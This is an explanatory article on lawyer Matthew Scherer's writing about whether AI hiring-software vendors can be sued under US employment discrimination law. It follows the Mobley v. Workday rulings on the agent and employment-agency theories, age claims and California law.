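# Matthew Scherer on the liability of AI hiring vendors and Mobley v. Workday

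## Whom US employment discrimination law allows applicants to sue

Many employers in the United States use software to sort job applications before a person reads them, and they often buy it from another company. The main federal statutes against employment discrimination do not explicitly address whether an applicant rejected by the software can sue the company that made it. These statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA). All three place duties on employers, employment agencies and labor unions, but none mentions vendors, meaning companies that supply hiring software to employers and are not themselves the employer offering the job. A rejected applicant can therefore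 sue a vendor under these statutes only if the vendor fits a category that Congress wrote with other businesses in mind.

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that vendors can fall into two of those categories, as agents of the employers they serve or as employment agencies. Law360's *Matthew Scherer (Portland, OR)* lists him in Oregon cases from 2016 and 2017 as a lawyer at Littler Mendelson, a large firm that represents employers. He has also represented employees, according to the Open Markets Institute's staff biography, *Matt Scherer*. By October 2023 he was a senior policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, where he worked on technology and workers' rights. He has since left. The Nation's *Matthew Scherer* (2026), an author page from November 2026, lists him as a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute and resident for artificial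 intelligence at the Roosevelt Institute, both policy organizations.

### Between the applicant and the employer

An automated hiring tool is software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects job applicants. Scherer (2023) gave three examples in *Employment Law Issues with Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for Oregon lawyers. Résumé screeners search for terms, or combinations of terms, that may indicate a suitable candidate. Personality and aptitude tests, some of which are video games, infer traits from candidates' responses. Video interview tools analyze recorded answers, and sometimes facial expressions and body language.

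The applicant may see very little of this. In *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, the law firm Cooley recounts how Derek Mobley, a job applicant, describes the application process in his lawsuit against the vendor Workday. Mobley would start on an employer's website, which sent him to Workday's platform. There he uploaded his résumé or typed in his history, and he says he also had to take Workday-branded assessments. He alleges that he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

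An applicant might guess from the hour of a rejection that nobody read the application, but would find it much harder to guess who made the decision. The employer may have required a certain license, and the software merely checked for it. Or the vendor's model may have given the applicant a low score because of patterns in data about other people, and a recruiter at the employer had chosen to reject everyone who scored below a cut-off. In the second case, the rejection depended on both the vendor's model and the employer's cut-off, so even someone who could see the whole system couldn't say that one of them alone made the decision.

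The employer may not be able to see it either. Scherer, King and Mrkonich explain in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* how developers typically build a predictive tool. The developers take records of people who have held the job or a similar one, label each record with, for example, a performance rating, and let an algorithm find the combination of attributes that best predicts the label. When an outside company develops the tool, the records may come from several employers. Deep learning passes data through many layers of an artificial neural network. The algorithm may be opaque even to its developer, because it transforms the original attributes so heavily that nobody can easily express the result in terms of, say, education or years of experience.

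That account fits deep learning better than it fits a simple keyword filter, which a vendor could easily explain. But an applicant who gets no explanation knows equally little in both cases. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, similarly warned in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain.

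### Agents and employment agencies

Title VII defines an employer as a person (including a corporation) in an industry affecting commerce who has at least fifteen employees, "and any agent of such a person" (42 U.S.C. § 2000e(b), reproduced in full in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*). The ADEA and the ADA have parallel definitions that also include agents. In general law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control.

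Lawyers can read "any agent" narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading only makes an employer liable for what its agents do, so the applicant still has to sue the employer. Under the broad reading, the agent is itself an employer, and the applicant can sue it directly. Cooley reports that in July 2024, at an early stage of Mobley v. Workday, the federal court adopted the broad reading for agents to whom an employer has delegated functions that employers traditionally perform.

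A vendor that counts as an employer in this way takes on an employer's duties. It may not refuse to hire someone because of a protected trait. It also may not "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants because of such a trait in a way that tends to deprive them of opportunities. A vendor may well argue that it never hires or refuses anyone because it has no job to offer, but it would have more trouble denying that its product classifies applicants.

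The next paragraph of the statute, section 2000e(c), defines an employment agency as a person who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer" or to procure opportunities for people to work for one. The key word is "procure". A recruiter who finds candidates for client companies is the obvious example. Title VII forbids an employment agency to refuse to refer someone for employment, or otherwise to discriminate, because of a protected trait.

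An applicant needs different facts to show that a vendor is an employer's agent than to show that it is an employment agency. The applicant can show that it is an agent with evidence of what a particular employer delegated to it and how much control that employer kept. Whether the vendor is an employment agency depends on its own line of business, regardless of the employer's control. The definition of an employment agency also sets no minimum number of employees and applies whether or not anyone pays for the service.

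Whether a vendor counts as an employment agency can depend heavily on what its software does. If a tool only ranks people who found the job themselves and applied, the vendor can argue that it procured nobody. A vendor whose tool finds "passive candidates", people who have not applied, and presents them to an employer is doing something much closer to recruiting. Scherer listed finding such candidates among the reasons employers use AI. A vendor that sells both products might be an employment agency for only one of them.

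Title VII allows complaints only against a closed list of respondents: employers, employment agencies, labor organizations, joint labor-management committees that control training, and certain federal entities. A vendor outside the list has no duty to applicants under the statute, even if its product is the reason an employer turned them away. Congress made it unlawful for labor organizations to "cause or attempt to cause" an employer to discriminate, but wrote no equivalent for other third parties. Mobley's lawyers also argued that Workday was an "indirect employer", which the court did not need to decide. State law may give applicants another claim. Mobley also sued under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) for aiding and abetting discrimination.

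The employer is still responsible for its own hiring practices, even if a vendor wrote the software. Suing the employer may be enough for an applicant who was rejected once. Mobley, however, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the same vendor's platform. If applicants can sue only employers, someone in his position would have to sue each one separately, with evidence of only one rejection in each case, even though the same flaw in the vendor's product may have caused them all.

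### What the applicant would have to prove

An applicant who can sue the vendor must still prove that it discriminated. The law recognizes two forms of discrimination, which require quite different evidence.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Programming a tool to reject everyone over 50 would be a clear example. Employers seldom leave such direct proof of intent, so courts let plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence to show it, under a framework named after the Supreme Court case McDonnell Douglas. Intent is harder to infer with software, because a model can disadvantage older applicants without anyone intending it, and an applicant who cannot see the model will struggle to show what its makers intended.

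Disparate impact is harm to a protected group, intended or not, from a practice that is neutral on its face and that the job does not adequately justify. Scherer and colleagues trace the doctrine to Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which Black employees challenged their employer's rule requiring new workers in all but the lowest-paying departments to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. The court of appeals found no violation because the rules did not mention race and the plaintiffs had not shown a racial purpose. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that neither requirement had a demonstrable relationship to success in the jobs and that the absence of bad intent did not make them lawful.

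Four years later, in Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody, the Court set out the three steps that courts still follow in disparate impact cases. Title VII now contains its own version of these steps.

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. If the parts of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the applicant may challenge the process as a whole. An opaque model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score looks like a natural candidate for this exception.
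2. The defendant then has to justify the practice by showing that it relates to the particular job and is consistent with business necessity. Here the burden is the defendant's, and it covers persuasion as well as the production of evidence.
3. Even if the defendant succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that would serve the employer's legitimate interest with less of the harmful effect, and that the defendant refuses to adopt.

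Age cases differ at the second step. Under the ADEA, a defendant can win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity.

The Court in Albemarle described the disparity required at the first step as a pattern "significantly different" from that of the pool of applicants, but it did not say whether it meant statistically significant. Federal agencies supplied a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

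Suppose that 200 younger and 200 older people apply through the same tool, and that it passes 100 of the younger and 60 of the older. The selection rates are 100/200, or 50 percent, and 60/200, or 30 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, well under 0.8. The tool would have had to pass 80 of the older applicants to reach the line. (The Guidelines actually frame the rule for race, sex and ethnic groups. With age, one is borrowing the arithmetic.)

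The ratio does not reflect how many people were screened. If the tool had passed 5 of 10 younger applicants and 3 of 10 older ones, the ratio would again be 0.6, but passing one more older applicant would raise it to 0.8. If the tool instead screened 20,000 people in each group and passed 50 percent of the younger and 45 percent of the older, the ratio would be 0.9, comfortably above 0.8, even though the gap would be 1,000 people and very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a large disparity if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and may act on a smaller one if it is significant in statistical and practical terms. Scherer and colleagues complain that these exceptions hedge the rule "to the point of meaninglessness". That seems a little harsh for the case of 200 and 200, where the ratio and the statistics agree,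 but it is a fair objection for a vendor whose tool screens tens of thousands of applicants.

The four-fifths rule is an enforcement guideline and does not decide liability. A ratio of 0.6 is evidence of disparate impact at the first step, but the defendant may still justify the tool at the second. A court may also find disparate impact when the ratio is 0.9.

The guideline may also be rescinded. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, then removed references to them from its regulations (OPM, 2026). The EEOC plans to rescind them as well. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised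 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the agencies' numerical benchmark but leave in place the three steps in Title VII, which have never included a number and which only Congress can repeal.

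## Scherer's earlier writing on AI, agency law and hiring algorithms

Several years before he took up the liability of hiring vendors, Scherer was writing about who should pay for the harm that AI causes. In June 2016 he began a series of short essays on how American courts might treat autonomous systems, which are AI systems that act without direct human supervision. He thought Congress was unlikely to legislate soon, so judges would compare these systems to things the law already covers, as common-law judges usually do with something new.

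### Wolves, employees and corporations

In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) offered five comparisons for AI systems. If courts treated a system like an animal, its owner's liability would depend on the kind of animal. A wolf's owner is liable if it kills a neighbor's chickens, even if the wolf had always been tame, while a chihuahua's owner is generally liable only after learning that this particular dog is dangerous. Autonomous weapons might be treated like wolves, and systems with a proven safety record like pets. If courts treated the system like an employee, the owner would have to choose and supervise it carefully, and if they treated it like a child, the owner would be responsible for it much as a parent is.

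The other two comparisons treat the system itself as a kind of person. Like a corporation, it could own property and be sued in its own name, and its owners would be liable only in limited circumstances. Or it could start out with a citizen's full civil rights and, like a prisoner, lose some of them by breaking the law. Scherer did not choose among the five. He thought the choice would probably depend on how skeptical people are of AI and whether they accept recognizing artificial persons at all.

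With a hiring tool, it isn't obvious who the "owner" would be. An employer that installs a program on its own computers looks like the owner. But if the employer subscribes to a service the vendor runs, the vendor still owns the software, maintains it and can switch it off, so the owner's duties might well fall on the vendor.

Later that month, in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, Scherer (2016) discussed the liability of companies that make and sell AI. From talking to other lawyers, he had the impression that courts would apply ordinary products liability, under which a company that designed, made or sold a defective product must usually pay for the harm the product causes, even if the company was careful. He considered this fair for technology that behaves predictably. He thought a system that keeps learning after the sale is different, because its behavior depends partly on experiences the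 seller cannot control. Sellers who feared liability would restrict what their systems could learn, and would lose some of the unexpected solutions that make AI attractive. He wrote that it might therefore eventually make sense to recognize AI systems as legal persons and limit the liability of their designers, manufacturers and owners.

That is close to the opposite of arguing that hiring vendors should be liable, but the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the 2016 argument depends on the seller losing control once the product reaches the customer, and a vendor that hosts its own tool keeps that control. Scherer was also tentative about AI personhood. In the next essay, which the think tank Future of Life Institute (2016) published in July, he saw reasons to give AI persons narrower rights than corporations have, and reasons to give them broader ones.

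Scherer's law review article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) does assign liability to sellers. He proposed a statute creating an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Designers, manufacturers and sellers would face only limited tort liability for a certified system. They would be strictly liable for an uncertified one, and jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. Because this is a proposal for new tort legislation, a court could not use it to decide whether a vendor counts as an employer under Title VII.

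Scherer returned to the legal status of these systems in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), which the Nevada Law Journal lists under agency law, animal law and business organizations. There he criticized a scheme that Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, devised to give software the practical powers of a legal person under existing law. In this scheme, a founder sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that binds it to do whatever a certain program decides, transfers the software to it, and then resigns, leaving the company with no members.

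Scherer objected that courts would not let the company continue after its only member left. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, summarizes this view as saying the scheme is "too crazy for courts to tolerate". He replies that the founder could avoid the problem by creating two companies and making each a member of the other before leaving. If that works, an injured person who sued such a company would find no human owner behind it, only the assets the founder left in it. Hiring vendors, by contrast, are ordinary companies with owners and managers.

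### Software as an agent, and the vendor as an agent

Legal writers on AI mostly apply agency law to the software itself. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, lists Scherer's Nevada article in a survey of writing on artificial agents, along with articles by Anat Lior and Dalton Powell. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, treats the AI system as the agent, and the human principal behind it pays for the damage it does. This follows from respondeat superior, the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The system has no money, so it is left out of the case. This rule is stricter than Scherer's 2016 comparison of AI systems to employees, under which the owner had only to choose and supervise the system with care.

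Under a literal reading of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law, software cannot be an agent. Kolt quotes its definition, which requires both principal and agent to be persons and to consent to the arrangement. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that the Restatement tries to separate persons from mere instrumentalities. Lior's position is compatible with this, since Lior offers an analogy and does not want the law to give AI systems rights or duties of their own.

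A vendor doesn't have this problem. A corporation is a legal person and can agree to act for someone else.

Suppose a hospital pays a vendor to screen applicants for nursing jobs, and the vendor's software rejects a qualified nurse. Under Lior's analogy, the software is the agent, and the nurse sues whoever controls it, which may be the hospital or the vendor. If the vendor is the hospital's agent, the software is only equipment the vendor uses to screen applicants. The nurse then needs only evidence about the dealings between the hospital and the vendor, not a theory of machine personhood.

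The consequences also differ. Lior's analogy moves liability from the agent to the principal, whereas calling the vendor an agent under the discrimination statutes, on the broad reading of "any agent", adds a second defendant alongside the hospital. Someone could reject the idea of AI agents and still think a vendor is an employer's agent, and a court could accept Lior's analogy without deciding whether vendors are employers' agents.

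### Three proposals for employers

Scherer wrote his main article on hiring algorithms, *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, with Allan King and Marko Mrkonich, both shareholders at Littler Mendelson. The article, written largely from the employer's side, describes most employers as eager to diversify their workforce and the law as discouraging them from using tools that could help. It proposes three changes in how courts and agencies apply Title VII.

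They would start by dropping statistical significance as the test for disparate impact. Courts have mostly asked whether the gap between two groups' pass rates is larger than chance would readily produce, and have usually drawn the line at 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. For two groups of n applicants each, with an overall pass rate of p, it is

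√(2p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose 100,000 men and 100,000 women apply, and a tool passes 50.0 percent of the men and 49.5 percent of the women. The overall pass rate is 0.4975, which gives a standard error of about 0.0022 for the difference between the two pass rates. The gap of 0.005 is about 2.2 standard errors, which counts as statistically significant even though the ratio of the pass rates is 0.99. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same gap would be only 0.2 standard errors.

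Scherer and colleagues also use a gap of half a percentage point, but suggest that thousands of observations may be enough to make it statistically significant. That is true if the tool passes nearly everyone. With pass rates of 99.5 and 99.0 percent, about 2,300 applicants in each group are enough. If the rates are near 50 percent, it takes about 77,000 in each group. Few employers see that many applicants for one job, but a vendor that screens for hundreds of employers could easily reach that number if a court let the plaintiff pool applicants across employers.

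Satisfying the four-fifths rule doesn't necessarily protect a defendant. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), a federal appeals court refused to let the rule override a statistically significant result and declined to require that the gap also be important in practice. Scherer and colleagues propose that courts instead ask whether the gap is large enough to worry a reasonable employer, with statistical significance as one factor alongside measures of the gap's size. They accept that this would make outcomes less certain. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the gap in the example above, where 500 fewer women than men get through, is trivial.

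The second proposal would let employers correct a tool, which Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) had made risky. In that case, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because using them would have had an adverse impact on Black and Hispanic candidates, and the Supreme Court held that throwing them out was disparate treatment. But the Court also accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test fairly before giving it. Scherer and colleagues argue that this permits two techniques developers can use while training a model.

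One technique is to make the model predict performance equally well for every group. The authors cite a case about a police fitness test that required seventeen push-ups. An expert witness said that a woman who did as many push-ups as a man would perform better than him on the job. The court reasoned that requiring different numbers of push-ups from men and women would hold them to the same standard, because each number would predict the same success at the task.

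The other technique trains the model against an adversary, a second algorithm that predicts each applicant's race or sex from the model's representation of the data. The model is penalized whenever the adversary predicts correctly, so it gradually stops relying on information that reveals the trait.

The adversarial technique is harder to defend than Scherer and his coauthors suggest. They call its goal "conditional independence," meaning that once one knows the attributes the tool used, an applicant's race reveals nothing more about the outcome. But almost any tool that ignores race meets that standard, including one that rejects everybody from a mostly Black neighborhood, since the address already determines the result. The technique actually has a stronger goal, that race reveal nothing about the outcome at all, which amounts to equal pass rates. Yet they warn that a developer who imposes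 equal pass rates directly may be breaking the law, even though the two methods seem to differ mainly in how they reach that result.

Both techniques require access to the model during training. An employer that buys a finished product lacks that access and can only ask the vendor to use them.

The third proposal concerns validation, which means showing that a tool's scores relate to job performance. Scherer and colleagues borrow the concept of essential job functions from the ADA. After properly studying the job, an employer could use software to reject people who cannot perform an essential function. Functions that are important but not essential could affect only an applicant's score or rank. For example, reading is essential for a machine operator who has to follow simple written instructions, even if it takes up little of the day. Courts would defer somewhat to the employer's choices.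 But the employer would have to show that the scores correlate with these functions and that it took reasonable steps to exclude irrelevant factors that are associated with protected traits.

Even employers often lack good data for this. A district attorney's office may know each prosecutor's win rate, but the best prosecutors may take the hardest cases and so win less often. A vendor knows even less about the job. It may have trained one model on data about employees of several companies, while Title VII requires a justification for the specific position. To defend its tool in court, a vendor would probably need each customer's own study of the job.

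Scherer and colleagues would also make it harder for an applicant to win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, because the applicant would have to prove that the employer had considered and rejected one. They reason that training usually finds a good model rather than the best possible one, so a plaintiff could always find a better one later. This makes sense for an employer that built its own tool. But an employer that bought one may never have seen another version of the model, and the applicant would then lose at this step even if the vendor had tried and discarded dozens. If only the employer can be a defendant, nobody can be held liable for rejecting those versions.

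### Who answers for the tool

Scherer and colleagues do not raise that problem because they do not discuss the vendor's own liability. They mention a "third party" developer once, to explain why training data may come from several companies, but do not consider whether such a developer could be an employment agency or the employer's agent.

Scherer and his colleagues firmly hold the employer responsible. Other writers had worried that employers might escape disparate treatment claims because a machine has no intentions. They reply that Title VII forbids rejecting someone "because of" a protected trait, a phrase about causation. Suppose a tool can infer sex with 99.9 percent accuracy from height, weight, college and recent clothing purchases, and then gives women lower scores. The women could plausibly argue that the tool rejected them because of their sex, even though nobody had given it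 that information.

The authors also rely on "cat's paw" cases, in which courts have held employers liable for acting uncritically on a biased subordinate's recommendation. They think a court that takes this view is very unlikely to excuse an employer for trusting a machine it chose to use.

An applicant suing a vendor could use part of that reasoning to help show that the vendor's score caused the rejection, even if a recruiter at the employer made the final decision. But in the cat's paw cases, the employer is liable for the subordinate's bias. To hold the vendor liable, the applicant must still show that the vendor meets the statute's definition of an employer or an employment agency, and neither the South Carolina article nor the 2016 essays argue that vendors do.

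The essays suggest that a seller's liability should depend on how much control it keeps over its product. In agency law, however, the control that matters is the employer's control over the vendor. A vendor that runs its tool with complete discretion would have little claim to the protection Scherer considered in 2016, but it would also be harder to describe as anyone's agent.

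## Mobley v. Workday: the claims and the rulings

In an ongoing lawsuit, a federal court in San Francisco has had to decide whether a vendor can be an employer's agent. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and was rejected every time. He filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and in February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

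In his first complaint, Mobley alleged that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in January 2024 because, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was involved in procuring employees. He had not specified whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. Lin let him amend the complaint and noted that he could add his side's theories, raised in its brief and at the hearing, that Workday was an agent of the employers or an "indirect employer".

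The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency argued that AI vendors could be directly liable under all three federal statutes. It also argued that Workday functions as an employment agency because it automatically rejects or advances candidates before referring them to employers. The EEOC cited its own guidance on hiring software, which it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. The deletion did little to weaken Mobley's agent theory, because Lin based her ruling on the text of the statutes and earlier court decisions.

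### The order of July 12, 2024

Workday asked Lin to dismiss the amended complaint too. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) therefore contains no findings about how Workday's software works.

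Workday argued that the statutes do not cover software vendors. Lin started from the statutes' definitions of an employer, which include the words "any agent". In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court had remarked that employers cannot avoid responsibility by delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had gone further and held the agents themselves liable. Lin relied on these cases to read "any agent" broadly, so that it covers a third party to which an employer has delegated one of its traditional functions.

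Choosing which applicants to reject and which to interview is clearly such a function. To show that employers had delegated it, Mobley quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and described rejection emails that arrived in the middle of the night. The emails are the weaker evidence. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a computer made the decision, but the computer could have been applying a rule that the employer wrote. Lin had to draw reasonable inferences in Mobley's favor at this stage, but Mobley will need more than this at trial.

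Lin saw no difference between delegating the work to people and delegating it to software. In Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association (1982), a precedent she relied on, a company calculated retirement benefits for an employer using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

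Most software vendors are still not liable as agents under this rule. Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, recommends some candidates and rejects others instead of applying the employer's criteria by rote. A single product could do both, since it might check for a license the employer requires and also score applicants with the vendor's own model.

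At the hearing, Workday also argued that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Lin, had ruled out this kind of liability in Miller v. Maxwell's International (1993). The court held in Miller that individual supervisors are not liable as agents under Title VII or the ADEA. It reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers because of their limited resources, and so could hardly have meant to expose individual employees to liability. It added that an employer facing liability will stop its supervisors from discriminating, so there is no need to let people sue the supervisors as well.

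Lin held that Workday had waived the argument by raising it so late. She said she would have rejected it anyway, because Workday is not an individual with limited resources and, on Mobley's account, its customers do not control it tightly, so a claim against it would not merely duplicate a claim against them. This reasoning is in tension with the control that a principal normally has over its agent. Lin's test depends on what the employer delegated and does not separately consider how much control the employer kept.

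She also worried that Workday's reading would let some discrimination go unpunished. She asked its lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But applicants could still sue each employer for disparate impact, which requires no intent, and disparate impact claims were the only federal claims Mobley had left after this order.

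Lin rejected the employment-agency theory that the EEOC had supported. She read "procure" to mean finding workers. Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and had no contact with Workday until he decided to apply. He alleged that Workday's systems "source candidates" but gave no facts to support this. Lin dismissed the theory without leave to amend.

Lin's narrow reading of "procure" helped the agent theory. Workday had argued that if agents were liable, the statutes would not need a separate category for employment agencies. Lin could answer that agencies find candidates, while agents carry out employers' own functions, such as rejecting candidates.

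Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley alleged no facts about what Workday intended. She accepted that the tools could plausibly infer his race from his degree and his age from his graduation in 1995, but this does not show that Workday intended them to reject him for either reason. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the discriminatory effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent such knowledge is not enough to prove intent. He may ask to restore these claims if he obtains evidence of intent. His California claim for aiding and abetting also failed because he had neither identified an employer that discriminated nor alleged that Workday knew about the discrimination.

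The disparate impact claims survived, largely because of the number of rejections. Lin compared Mobley's record to that of more than 100 qualified applicants like him who all fail at one employer. That comparison is generous to Mobley because one person's applications are not independent. The same résumé goes to every employer, and any weakness in it counts against the applicant every time. Rejections of 100 different people would be much better evidence. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness's testimony: in 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. At that rate, 100 independent applications would all fail only about once in 2,700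 tries, but 100 applications from one person would all fail more often.

### The age collective

On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other affected people can join by opting in. Four other applicants over 40 had already joined Mobley. The standard at this stage is low, and meeting it only means that the court approves a notice to people who might want to join.

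The collective consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that nobody could belong to the collective because it does not recommend anyone. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin cited Workday's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature in response. The feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that a person with a "low" score could count as someone denied a recommendation, even if the software cannot reject anybody without the employer's participation.

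Lin excluded people whom the software had screened only by criteria the employer selected, for the same reason that the spreadsheet company is not an agent. Others are included only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. She left the parties to work out which scores amount to a recommendation.

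Workday also pointed out that employers can switch the AI features off and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin thought the members had enough in common, because they all wanted to know whether one recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. Even unqualified applicants could ask the court to stop the practice, though they might not be able to get damages, since the injury they allege is having to compete on unequal terms.

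In a brief that Lin quotes in the order, Workday said that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday". *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) instead describes the collective as aggregating about 1.1 billion "processed" applications. The later figures for 2024 make Workday's statement believable, as they imply well over 300 million unsuccessful applications in that year alone. The 1.1 billion figure counts applications rather than people, so it is not the size of the collective. Lin also observed that it was not limited to the collective as defined, which excludes applicants under 40 and those whom no AI feature assessed. Workday had offered the number to show that the group would be too large, and Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

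In July 2025, according to Chang, Lin added two HiredScore features to the case. Workday had acquired HiredScore the year before. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an article based on Workday's court filings, says that Spotlight measures how well an application matches a job and that Fetch shows recruiters past applicants. Fetch looks more like procuring employees than anything Mobley described in 2024, but Lin had dismissed the employment-agency theory before adding Fetch to the case.

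More than 15,000 applicants joined the lawsuit by the March 7, 2026 deadline, which the plaintiffs' lawyers announced in Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026).

### Age claims after Loper Bright

The collective depends on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA, a question Lin had dealt with in a footnote in 2024. Title VII's disparate impact provision protects both employees and applicants, but the matching provision of the ADEA mentions only employees. For that reason, two federal appeals courts have held that applicants cannot bring such claims about age, in Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds (2016) and Kleber v. CareFusion (2019). Lin instead followed Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2017), an earlier decision of her own court that allows them.

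In January 2026 Workday argued that Rabin was no longer good law. The Supreme Court had held in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) that judges may no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. According to Chang, Workday contended that Rabin rested on that kind of deference to the EEOC. Workday also cited Congress's failed attempts to amend the ADEA to cover applicants.

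Lin rejected both arguments on March 6. HR Dive reports that she found the Supreme Court had turned down similar arguments about failed amendments, and that the end of deference did not disturb the earlier precedent. In her view, Rabin was "not contingent on deference to agency interpretation". In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the ruling's effect as "not much, carry on". That is fair for Mobley's own case, because Lin had taken the same position two years earlier.

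The question matters a great deal to the 15,000 people who joined the collective, which covers only the ADEA claim. Workday asked for permission to take the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, and both sides had finished their briefs by late April, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026). Lin refused because she thought an appeal in the middle of the case would not advance it, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on July 6. Workday can still appeal after a final judgment. If it won on this point, the collective would end, but the race and disability claims and Lin's reading of "any agent" in Title VII and the ADA do not depend on the ADEA.

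### The California and disability claims

In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three named plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, along with claims of sex discrimination under Title VII and of sex, race and age discrimination under FEHA. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the FEHA claims because the plaintiffs had not connected them to California, but she let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. In their next complaint, they alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and that the screening and rejection happen there too.

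This was enough for Lin, who let the FEHA claims proceed on June 22. Workday had argued that any liability it had as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on Raines v. U.S. Healthworks (2023). There the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that FEHA regulates. The new claims therefore don't require Workday to have known that an employer was discriminating, the requirement that defeated the aiding-and-abetting claim. They also rest on a decision by the state's highest court, whereas Lin had to look to appeals courts elsewhere for the agent theory under federal law.

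Workday argued that FEHA should not apply to applicants outside California. Lin held that regulating what a company does inside California is not extraterritorial, even if the applicant lives elsewhere. At a hearing a week earlier, she had called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries.

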